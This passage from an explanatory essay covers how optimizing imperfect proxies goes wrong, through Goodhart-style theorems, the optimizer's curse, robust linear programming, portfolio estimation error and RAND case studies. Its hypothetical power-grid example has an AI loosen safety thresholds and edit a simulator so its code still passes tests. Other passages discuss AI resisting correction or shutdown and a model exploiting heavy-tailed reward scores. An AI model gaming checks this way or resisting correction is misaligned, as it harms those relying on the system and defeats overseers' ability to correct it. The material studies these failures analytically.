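In the recommendation example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the optimizer. The guarantee requires an optimizer that wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between reviews. If it may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once.

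Neth objects that this repair requires people to know the sensitivity of every attribute, when they use proxies because they cannot measure everything. He suggests stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but it fails when the damage is delayed. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a family of proxies, each with its own limit on acceptable loss. These limits work as constraints, and at the clinic one might be a minimum number of checks. Neth notes that sets of proxies in general can still miss something that nobody can measure.

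### Objectives that include everything

The proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model omits some attributes entirely. Neth calls this a subset proxy and points out that there are other kinds. People might include all the right attributes but weight them wrongly, or they might measure something that is only correlated with what they value, as Dantzig did with dry weight. Theorem 1 extends to correlated measures, because its proof uses only the proxy and the resource limit, but it does not cover wrong weights.

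Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) replied to this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They studied proxies that rise with every attribute people value and differ from human values only in how they trade off those attributes. Optimizing any such proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. This gives some protection, but parts of the frontier may be very bad. If the feasible set is bounded, there is a proxy of this kind whose optimization brings human value down to η or below exactly when the frontier contains a state worth η or less. In their restaurant example, the proxy rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it can still score highest where satisfaction has been sacrificed completely.

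In the recommendation example, if the designers add diversity and well-being to the proxy but give each only a tenth of the weight of revenue, the total is about 15.5, compared with 14.1 when they leave both out. Including an attribute in the objective therefore helps little if its weight is much too small. The lowest total on the frontier is 10, which occurs when the whole resource goes into one attribute. A proxy that includes all four attributes can lead to that total but not to a lower one.

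Cross and colleagues also consider developers who compare a proxy with human values across many states and accept it if the two rarely differ. Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches and crash if both trains turn.

| Which trains turn | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

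The proxy is right about three states in four, and maximizing it causes the crash. In general, if people consider none of the N possible states perfect, a proxy that leads to the worst state can pass the test whenever the developers tolerate disagreement on at least 1/N of the states. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so a proxy could agree with people on 99.9999% of them and still rank a crash highest. The test is somewhat stronger when people consider some states perfect. If they gave a value of 1 to letting both trains go straight, a proxy that led to the crash would have to be wrong about both that state and the crash, and could pass only if the developers tolerated disagreement on half the states.

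They define an optimizer as any rule that moves probability towards states with high proxy values as its power, k, increases. This definition doesn't require an agent. One such rule makes the chance of each state proportional to its initial chance × e^(k × proxy value), much like the resets of the Outcome Pump. If all four railway states start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50.

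A more general bound shows why agreement on most states is not enough. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) contains a proof that, for any set of options and any proxy, the value lost by maximizing the proxy is at most:

(true value of the best option − highest proxy score) + largest overestimate

At the junction this is (0.9 − 1.0) + 1.0 = 0.9, which exactly equals the loss from the crash. The bound depends on the proxy's worst overestimate, however accurate the proxy is elsewhere.

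For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough if it samples states from a smooth distribution and permits some disagreement. They add a spike to the human value function at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score. If the spike is narrow enough, the altered function passes the test.

These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist but do not show that they are likely. Cross and colleagues say this and call the spiked function "not particularly natural". Estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, which their model does not cover. Railway engineers would also test crashes first instead of sampling settings at random. The worry is more serious for states that nobody thinks to test. Errors that arise at random rather than by construction need separate calculations.

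*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which the proxy fails without giving a large reward to the worst state. A system earns a reward of M when it reaches its final goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy omits nothing from the true reward, and its only error is to give a reward of M/20 at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. If the system could reach the goal once every 100 steps, it would average M/100 per step. It would get more proxy reward by staying on the stepping stone forever, which earns M/20 per step.

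### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to saying when harm is likely, but they need stronger assumptions. Their objective scores outcomes regardless of the actions that lead to them, and the designer must fix it before the optimizer learns about its environment. The optimizer then learns the environment thoroughly and chooses the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected score. The theorem concerns how much information about human preferences the objective must contain for the result to be safe.

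They define catastrophe by comparing two policies. One acts at random, using no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. The other knows the environment thoroughly but optimizes a random objective. They assume that the random policy does much better, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the results of the two policies.

The assumption rests on the idea that causing great harm takes competence. A humanoid robot with a random policy just falls over, but a very capable robot with a random objective might change the world beyond recognition. In another example, an AI system maintains the software for a power grid. If it made random changes, the operators would probably reject them. If it skilfully minimized the number of outages, it might loosen the safety thresholds, because most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings.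 It might then modify the simulator so that the code still passed its tests. The result could be a catastrophic blackout.

Random behaviour is safe in the model by assumption. That assumption is reasonable for a robot lying on a floor but not for a car moving at speed, where random steering would be deadly.

The main theorem gives a lower bound:

information needed, in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximizing a random objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

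The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. In the simplest version of the proof, the outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. Since any group could be the attainable one, the objective has to rank a safe outcome at the top of every group, which requires separate information for each.

For example, suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer will settle for an even chance of a safe result. Each group then needs about 4 bits, for a total of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by suggesting that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of entries. D would be that large only if safe outcomes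 were astronomically rare. They could be that rare if nearly all conceivable sequences of observations look nothing like the ordinary world, but the figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. In practice they are related, since a person who dislikes blackouts on Monday also dislikes them on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters, and all outcomes in a cluster have the same value. They argue that the number of entries in the plan may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But this version still assumes that values in different clusters are unrelated, so it does not account for how a broad principle that applies across many clusters could help the designer. How much such principles would reduce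 the bound is an open question.

Even an objective with very little information can be useful if the search is weak enough. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They let the optimizer choose a mixture of policies, P, that maximizes:

λ × (expected proxy score) − (divergence of P from random behaviour)

The number λ is the optimization pressure. At zero the system behaves randomly, and as λ grows it approaches pure maximization. For any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ make the system do better than random behaviour. This requires only that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. In the recommendation example, the total similarly climbs from 16 to 20 before it falls.

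This is another existence theorem, and it gives the designer no way to find the right λ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimization must be limited because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. If so, the limit has to be cautious, which sacrifices some of the possible benefit. Developers already limit optimization when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring options, for the same reason.

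### Which results need an agent

Most of these proofs require only that something finds the highest-scoring option and that somebody carries it out.

| Result | What the optimizer does | What the options must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Corner solutions | Returns a best plan | Objective and constraints are linear |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 1 | Reaches the highest proxy score | All attributes draw on one resource |
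| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 2 | The same | An omitted attribute can fall very low |
| Cross and colleagues, railway | Moves probability towards high scores | One option is terrible and overrated |
| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* | Follows a policy for many steps | The system can stay at a rewarded means |
| Marklund and colleagues, information bound | Learns the environment, then picks the best policy | Safe outcomes are rare and hard to attain |

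None of the proofs requires goals that persist between runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let their robot run indefinitely, but Theorem 1 uses only the fact that the final state has the highest score. A program that calculated and printed this state in a single run would make the same recommendation. The gradual path matters only for the rise and fall of utility along the way, and people have no decline to notice when a program goes straight to its answer. Deception is not necessary either, as *Alignment via Generalization* observes.

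The theorems assume that the chosen option is carried out, so they apply to a tool without the power to act only when people follow its advice. This matters most for the information bound, which assumes that the designer supplies all information about human preferences before the optimizer learns its environment. A person who reads a plan and rejects it supplies more information afterwards, which the bound does not cover. Review may still be slow. If only one attainable outcome in 1,000 is safe and the objective gives no guidance, a reviewer who never made a mistake would on average reject 999 plans before approving one.

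Only an agent can resist correction, and this resistance matters only when people try to use the repairs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second repair works only if the robot does not prevent people from changing the proxy, and Neth's works only if the system lets people switch it off. *Take Goodhart Seriously* similarly argues that errors in the objective and strong optimization produce the failure, and that agency turns it into a loss of control.

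Agents also tend to have more options. The software agent on the power grid could edit the simulator because it had access to the code. A planning program that chose only which power stations to run could not edit the simulator, however hard it searched. It could still leave the grid with no reserve capacity if nobody had written a constraint requiring some.

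## Calculations showing how small errors grow under optimization

The proxies in those theorems leave something out or are wrong by construction. Many real models include every quantity that matters but fail because some of the figures, which people estimated from limited data, are slightly off. If the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they cancel out on average for an option picked at random, but not for the option with the highest score.

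### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options whose true value is zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to overestimate the chosen option by that amount, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. The bias comes from picking the highest estimate, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

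The same thing happens when the options differ in value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is unbiased and so equals that option's true value on average. No option is worth more than the best one, so the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option chosen. It is strictly higher on average if the errors are ever large enough to cause a worse option to be chosen.

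A longer list of options gives more chances of a large lucky error. If all the options are worth zero and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected disappointment grows as follows:

| Options compared | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The growth is slow, but an optimizer may compare a huge number of plans. Similar plans share many of the same errors, so a million plans may behave more like a few hundred independent ones.

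Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are a distance Δ apart. Their program contained an error, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, published new figures:

| Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
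| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction makes the problem much worse. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the right one 73% of the time but still overestimates its value by more than half a standard deviation.

An option can disappoint without causing harm. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the chosen option may still be the best one available, even though the estimate of what it will achieve is too optimistic. In the example with three worthless options, the analyst loses nothing by choosing one instead of another.

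The overestimate does harm when people compare the winner with something outside the search. Suppose the clinic's manager knows from experience that the present timetable is worth 0.5, and a program proposes three new timetables that are all worth zero. About 67% of the time, at least one of them will have an estimate above 0.5, and the manager will switch and lose 0.5. With ten proposals, this happens about 98% of the time. A bigger search makes the mistake more likely even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

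Harm can also arise when some estimates are noisier than others. A noisier estimate is more likely to be very high, so picking the top score favours the options that people know least about.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the correction is:

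corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

Here m is the value the analyst would have expected before any analysis, s is the standard deviation of true values among options of this kind, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the correction moves it to m.

With m = 0 and s = 1, an option A with an estimate of 2 and an error of σ = 1 has a corrected estimate of 2 × 1/2 = 1. Option B has an estimate of 3 and an error of σ = 2, so its corrected estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. The correction therefore changes the top-ranked option from B to A.

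If m, s and σ are right, the correction removes the curse completely. Each corrected figure is then the average true value of all options that would have produced such an estimate, and choosing the option with the highest corrected figure adds no bias. But the analyst has to supply m and s, and assuming s = 1 for the three worthless options would only halve the disappointment, from 0.85 to about 0.42.

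The formula also assumes a bell curve. With a bell curve, a higher raw score always means a higher expected value, so a harder search always helps at least a little. With other kinds of error, a higher score can mean a lower expected value, and a harder search can make the result worse.

### When a harder search stops helping

A single enormous error, like the one that put vinegar in Dantzig's menu, behaves quite differently from small errors spread over every figure. The table below compares the two kinds for candidates whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the middle column, every score has an error, and the errors also follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. In the right-hand column, 999 scores in 1,000 are exactly right, and the other is too high by anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

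| Candidates compared | True value of the winner, small errors everywhere | True value of the winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When every candidate's score has a small error, about half of the winner's score reflects its true value, however many candidates there are. If errors are rare but large, a search through 100 candidates usually includes none and does very well. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten have such errors, and the one with the largest error wins, so the result is no better than a random pick. Someone who had tested the search on only 100 candidates would probably not have seen this failure and would have had good reason to trust the search.

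Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when each pattern occurs. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and they accept only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t. Raising t means selecting harder. If V and X are independent and V has a finite average, two results follow:

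- The expected true value rises without limit if V has no upper bound and P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) falls to zero as t grows.
- The expected true value falls back to the average of V if X is subexponential and, for some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) falls to zero as t grows.

The first condition means the error has a very light tail, so each further step up becomes much rarer than the last. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the ratio is 0.14 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 3. "Subexponential" describes a heavy tail, in which extreme values are rare but far less rare than under a bell curve. When two such errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is huge. The second condition also requires large errors to be much more common than equally large true values. The errors in the table only approximate a heavy tail, because they stop at 1,000 and a heavy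 tail has no upper limit.

Heavy tails also weaken the safeguard of keeping a trained model close to an earlier version of itself. Developers often measure this distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the original, by very occasionally producing outputs with extremely high scores.

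For example, suppose the original model has a 1/t³ chance of producing a score above t. A new policy can raise the average score by 10 or more by producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, which requires a divergence of about 0.15 from the original model. It can get the same gain by producing a score above a million in one output in 100,000, which requires a divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance instead fell exponentially, as e^(−t), both methods would require a divergence of about 10.

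The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce other policies, and note that a light-tailed or bounded score rules the problem out. The two learned reward models they sampled appeared to be light-tailed.

Even a light-tailed error can stop optimization from raising the true value, V, if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard bell curve. Candidates with V between −1 and 1 have a bell-shaped error with standard deviation 2, and all others have none. The error averages zero at every level of V. Yet a mediocre candidate with V = 1 reaches a score of 10 about three times in a million, whereas a candidate with a true value of 10 turns up less than once in 10²³. Nearly every very high score therefore belongs to a mediocre candidate. As the score grows without limit, the expected true value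 levels off at 0 according to Kwa and colleagues, although direct calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy range. They believe that real errors and true values are usually related, so this problem matters in practice.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to relate the effect of optimization to the tails of the true goal and of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Optimization remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, meaning that it lowers the expected value of the goal. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. In the example with rare large errors, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 lowers the expected value, but the outcome is still as good as choosing at random. A result much worse than random requires another condition, such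 as large errors that occur mainly on bad options. The railway proxy met this condition because the only option it overestimated was the crash.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a discrepancy can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves free. This is a judgement about which errors are common. Nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy, because nobody can write down the true goal to compare with the proxy. People can sometimes check for large errors in narrower problems. For example, a planner with a table of 500 foods can look for entries that are wrong by a factor of 100.

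### Ninety linear programs

Errors in the constraints can make an optimal plan infeasible. A plan at a corner of the feasible set meets several constraints with nothing to spare, so it breaks a constraint if the true figure is worse than the one in the model.

*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) measures how badly small data errors can affect optimal solutions, using 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection for testing optimization software that includes problems from industry. One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) prints its constraint 372, which has coefficients such as 8.598819 and 84.644257. The book argues that numbers like these describe technological processes or forecasts, and that nobody knows them to more than three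 or four digits.

The constraint requires a certain sum to be at least 23.387. In the optimal solution, eight of the sum's variables are above zero. One contributes +104,958.3 and the other seven together contribute −104,934.9, which leaves exactly the required 23.4. If each of the seven negative coefficients is really 0.1% larger in magnitude, the sum drops by 104.9, a shortfall of about 450% of the required value. With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution breaks the constraint half the time, and the shortfall exceeds 150% of the required value with probability 0.18. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), a survey by the same researchers, gives the 450% figure for an error of 0.01%, but the printed coefficients yield only 45% at that level.

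"Robust Solutions of Linear Programming Problems Contaminated with Uncertain Data" (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) tests how small data errors affect the optimal solutions of 90 linear programs from the NETLIB collection. It treats all coefficients in equality constraints as exact, as well as any coefficient in an inequality constraint that is a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. It changes the other coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checks whether the original optimal solution still satisfies the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's right-hand side. In six of those, the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

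The right-hand side of constraint 372 is a small difference between two large totals, so the 450% shortfall is only 0.1% of either total. Whether it matters depends on what the 23.4 stood for. If it was a safety reserve, the plan used up the reserve several times over, but if it was a rounding margin in the accounts, the shortfall had little effect. The other 77 problems had no violation above 50%. The study does show that errors far below normal measurement accuracy can make an optimal plan impossible to carry out as written, and that this isn't an isolated case.

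The 2002 survey gives an example of such fragility in an antenna with 40 rings, where the optimizer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring. It has to keep the response between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions, and make the strongest response in a range of unwanted directions as small as possible. The best design gets that down to 0.018, but random errors of up to 0.1% in the amplifications raise it to between 97 and 536. The design reaches 0.018 only because large contributions cancel almost perfectly, and tiny errors spoil the cancellation.

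### The robust counterpart

Robust optimization deals with this by requiring a plan to satisfy the constraints for every value of the uncertain figures within a stated range. Without the rule about follow-up checks, the clinic's best plan was 30 operations of 2 hours each, which used all 60 staff hours. If operations actually average 2.2 hours, the plan needs 66 hours.

Write the constraint in general form as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ b, where each time aⱼ may differ from its usual value āⱼ by up to δⱼ in either direction. The constraint holds for all possible times exactly when it holds for the worst ones. A deviation in aⱼ can add at most δⱼ|xⱼ| to the left-hand side, so the robust counterpart is:

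ā₁x₁ + ā₂x₂ + δ₁|x₁| + δ₂|x₂| ≤ b

The last two terms are a safety margin that grows as the plan relies more on uncertain figures. A linear program can handle the absolute values with a few extra variables, so the new problem is about as easy to solve as the old one.

If an operation can take anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 hours and a check always takes 1, the clinic needs the constraint 2.2x + y ≤ 60 to be sure of never running out of hours. An hour of operating then earns at least 2.27, which is still more than the 2 earned by an hour of checks. If fractions are allowed, the best plan is therefore 27.3 operations and no checks, and revenue falls 9%, from 150 to 136.

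This version guards against every figure being at its worst at the same time. When the errors are independent, that is very unlikely, and a smaller margin will do:

ā₁x₁ + ā₂x₂ + Ω × √(δ₁²x₁² + δ₂²x₂²) ≤ b

If the errors follow a bell curve and each δ is a standard deviation, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−Ω²/2). This bound is about 1% for Ω = 3 and roughly one in a million for Ω = 5.24.

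This protection worsens the result much more in some problems than in others. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that in every NETLIB problem, a robust solution that allows for 0.1% error worsens the objective by less than 1%. They also give a small example in which a drug company can extract an ingredient from either of two raw materials. The ingredient works out at $9,995 a gram from the first and $10,000 from the second, so the ordinary optimum buys only the first. But the first material's ingredient content varies by 2%, compared with 0.5% for the second. The ordinary plan has a calculated profit of $8,820, which falls to $6,929 when the content is low. The robust plan buys only the second material and earns a guaranteed $8,295, about 6% less than the ordinary plan's calculated profit. The antenna loses more. With the square-root margin, its unwanted response is 0.065, more than three times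 the ideal 0.018, but it stays near 0.065 even with errors of 2%.

A robust solution protects only against variation in terms that the model already contains. The clinic's robust plan still has no follow-up checks. If operations might take up to 2.6 hours, the best robust plan would be 60 checks and no operations, which is just as absurd. No choice of δ adds the missing rule to the model. Ben-Tal and colleagues state that the method takes the structure of the problem as known, and that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie inside the stated range.

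The planner has to judge how wide the range should be. An allowance of 0.1%, or even 10%, for error in Dantzig's figure for the water in vinegar would have left vinegar on the menu. Setting an allowance wide enough to catch the mistake would have required somebody to suspect that entry, and anyone who suspected it could have looked it up. Engineers who design a railway bridge often make parts 30 to 50% thicker than the calculation requires, and a planner can likewise widen the range to protect against unidentified errors in known figures, though the resulting plan will usually do less well on its objective. Sensitivity analysis, the older method, measures how the answer changes when the data change, but does not by itself produce a safer plan.

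### Optimized portfolios and equal shares

Mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, seeks the mix of assets with the best balance of expected return and risk. It needs estimates of each asset's expected return and of how the returns vary together. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 models of this kind with putting an equal share of the money into each asset, which needs no estimates. The paper tested the models on seven sets of real returns, with data from later months than the estimates were based on. No model was consistently better than equal shares on risk-adjusted return, on the value of the results to a cautious investor, or on the amount of trading required.

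A two-asset example in their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how the damage arises. Both assets have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The right portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimal shares are in proportion to:

first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

When scaled to add up to 100%, these weights become 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The portfolio's estimated return is about 14.4%. Its true expected return is still 8%, because both assets earn 8%, but its volatility rises from 20% to about 26%. An error of one percentage point has inflated the estimated return by about 6.4 points and led to a worse portfolio than the one it replaced.

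The draft also calculates that, for a portfolio of 25 US assets, the basic method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data before one could expect it to beat equal shares. For 50 assets, it would need more than 6,000 months. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Methods designed to cope with estimation error, including a robust one, reduced the requirement only moderately. The method with the best risk-adjusted return ignored expected returns, minimized risk, and was not allowed to hold negative amounts, but its advantage over equal shares was not statistically significant in any of the seven datasets.

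Researchers have argued about the finding since, and several have proposed strategies that they say beat equal shares. Gelmini and Uberti repeated the study with data up to 2023 in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (2024). Again, no strategy won on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat equal shares than in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this increase to more volatile markets. Most of their data series begin in 1982 or 1992, so they overlap with the original data, which ended in 2004.

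In DeMiguel and colleagues' tests on stocks grouped by sector, the basic mean-variance portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) of 0.49 on the data used to choose it, but only 0.14 on later data. Equal shares had a ratio of 0.22 on the later data, although the gap between the two was not statistically significant. On another dataset, of 24 portfolios, the same method had a ratio of 0.42 on later data, against 0.19 for equal shares, but it did worse than equal shares on the measure of value to a cautious investor. Their simulations suggest that optimizing is most likely to help when there are few assets, a long record of returns, and a large true advantage over equal shares.

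## Case reports from operations research

Investors know roughly what they want, a good return for the risk, but many planners first have to decide what to measure. The economist Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division from 1948 to 1961, thought his colleagues did this carelessly. Hitch (1953) complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that researchers usually took the first plausible measure that came to mind or, if several did, tried them all and let a commander compromise among the results.

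### Hitch's warning

His colleague Roland McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, defined sub-optimization as a choice among a narrow range of options, made by someone below the top of an organization. A delivery department that minimizes its own costs may raise the factory's costs. McKean accepted that all practical analysis is incomplete in this way, but warned that some partial optimizations could give worse results than flipping coins. In one example, soldiers buy their own clothing from an allowance and so take care of it, as the Defense Department wants. If they also had to buy their rifles and grenades from the allowance, they might save money in ways that serve the department much less well.

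The mathematician Bernard Koopman had discussed judging a formation of convoy escorts by its chance of preventing submarines from getting through. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, replied that a navy could probably do best on this measure by keeping all its ships in harbour. If that were ruled out, the best choice would be extremely dense screens of escorts. The navy could then form only a few screens, and Hitch doubted that enough shipping could cross the Atlantic.

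To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose a navy has 60 escorts and sends merchant ships in convoys of 40. One submarine attacks each convoy and sinks four ships if it gets through.

| Escorts per convoy | Convoys that can sail | Chance that the submarine gets through | Merchant ships that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5% | 40 |
| 20 | 3 | 20% | 118 |
| 10 | 6 | 40% | 230 |
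| 5 | 12 | 60% | 451 |

The formation with the best score delivers the fewest ships. If the planners add a rule that at least three convoys must sail, the plan with the best score sends exactly three, and 118 ships arrive. The rule now determines how much cargo crosses the ocean, although nobody has analysed whether three is the right number.

Hitch concluded that planners should beware of criteria "repeatedly hedged by constraints to prevent them from giving absurd results". Dantzig's limits on bouillon and bran were such hedges. Hitch wanted a measure that matched the purpose of escorts, which was to keep war shipping moving. A measure chosen for that purpose can still give a bad answer. Counting the ships that arrive on one crossing favours five escorts per convoy, but the navy would then lose about 29 of its 480 merchant ships each time and would soon run short.

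He thought results depended far more on the criterion than on the mathematical model, which researchers studied and debated at length. He suspected they neglected criteria because they regarded value judgements as unscientific. He didn't think letting the customer choose the criterion was enough, since the customer might understand its implications even less than the analyst did.

### RAND's choice of bomber

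RAND had recently made this mistake on a large scale. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) describes a study, completed in March 1950, that covered 400,000 combinations of atomic bombs and bombers. Edwin Paxson's team looked for the forces that would do the most damage in a single strike on the Soviet Union, given a fixed budget and a fixed amount of fissile material. The team compared aircraft by damage per unit of cost, per pound of aircraft lost and per crew lost, and turboprops beat jets on all three ratios.

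A ratio of targets destroyed to aircraft lost can favour a force that achieves very little. A force that destroys 10 targets and loses 2 aircraft scores 5, while one that destroys 40 targets and loses 10 scores only 4. Staff at the Air University, under General George Kenney, pointed out that the study also left out the value of bombers that survived the strike and could fly again. They argued that jets would be more efficient if the budget were larger. The Air Force rejected the study's recommendation.

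Watts thinks the Air Force was right to reject the study's recommendation, and cites the B-52, a jet bomber that entered service in 1955 and was still flying when he wrote. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody built the turboprop fleet for comparison, and the Korean War more than tripled a defence budget that the study had assumed would stay small. The Air Force had also ordered jets in 1948, so it had other reasons to dislike the recommendation. But its staff were able to examine the study, and they found the weak points in a handful of assumptions without needing to check 400,000 combinations.

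### New York's fire companies

New York's Fire Department began working with the New York City-Rand Institute in 1968, when demand for its services was rising sharply. The analysts looked for fire companies that the city could close or move. According to UFOA, the fire officers' union, the analysts identified areas with short response times and asked whether an area could lose a company and still have response times as short as those of other areas with the same hazard rating. They called this "improving balance".

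RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) predicts travel time from a region's size, its number of companies, its alarm rate and the time that companies spend on each alarm. A simple model with these ingredients is:

average distance is proportional to: √(area ÷ companies free to respond)

companies free to respond = companies stationed there − (alarms per hour × company-hours per alarm)

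If a region has nine companies and alarms keep two busy, closing one leaves six free instead of seven and lengthens the average journey by 8%. When seven are busy, the same closure leaves one free instead of two and lengthens the average journey by 41%. An average over quiet and busy nights can therefore make a closure look safer than it is.

The balance rule can also increase total waiting time if the hazard rating does not reflect how often fires occur. Suppose one area has 1,000 fires a year and a response time of 3 minutes, and another has 200 fires a year and a response time of 4 minutes. If moving a company makes both times 3.5 minutes, the areas are balanced, but the total waiting time for the year's 1,200 fires rises from 3,800 minutes to 4,200.

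Response time was also only a proxy for deaths and damage, as the analysts knew. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses using internal measures as proxies for wider ones, and how to handle rare events such as loss of life. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) later used records of 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970 to study how damage varied with the distance that the first company travelled. It estimates that only 3 to 7% of fires were already serious when the department dispatched a company. In the rest, a quick response could still make a difference. By the time this study appeared, the city had been closing companies for over four years.

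*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* records that the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others in November 1972. In areas with many fires, the department also began sending fewer companies in the initial response to alarms that seemed less serious. Fires destroyed much of the South Bronx during the 1970s. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Deborah and Rodrick Wallace (2017) blame these fires largely on cuts in fire service that the institute and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976.

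RAND could only recommend closures, and John T. O'Hagan, the head of the department, was best placed to refuse them. In *The Fires*, Joe Flood accuses O'Hagan of deliberately depriving poor neighbourhoods of protection on the basis of faulty information from RAND. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, calls Flood's facts false or misleading and his analysis flawed. The Wallaces, outsiders with no power to decide, obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures.

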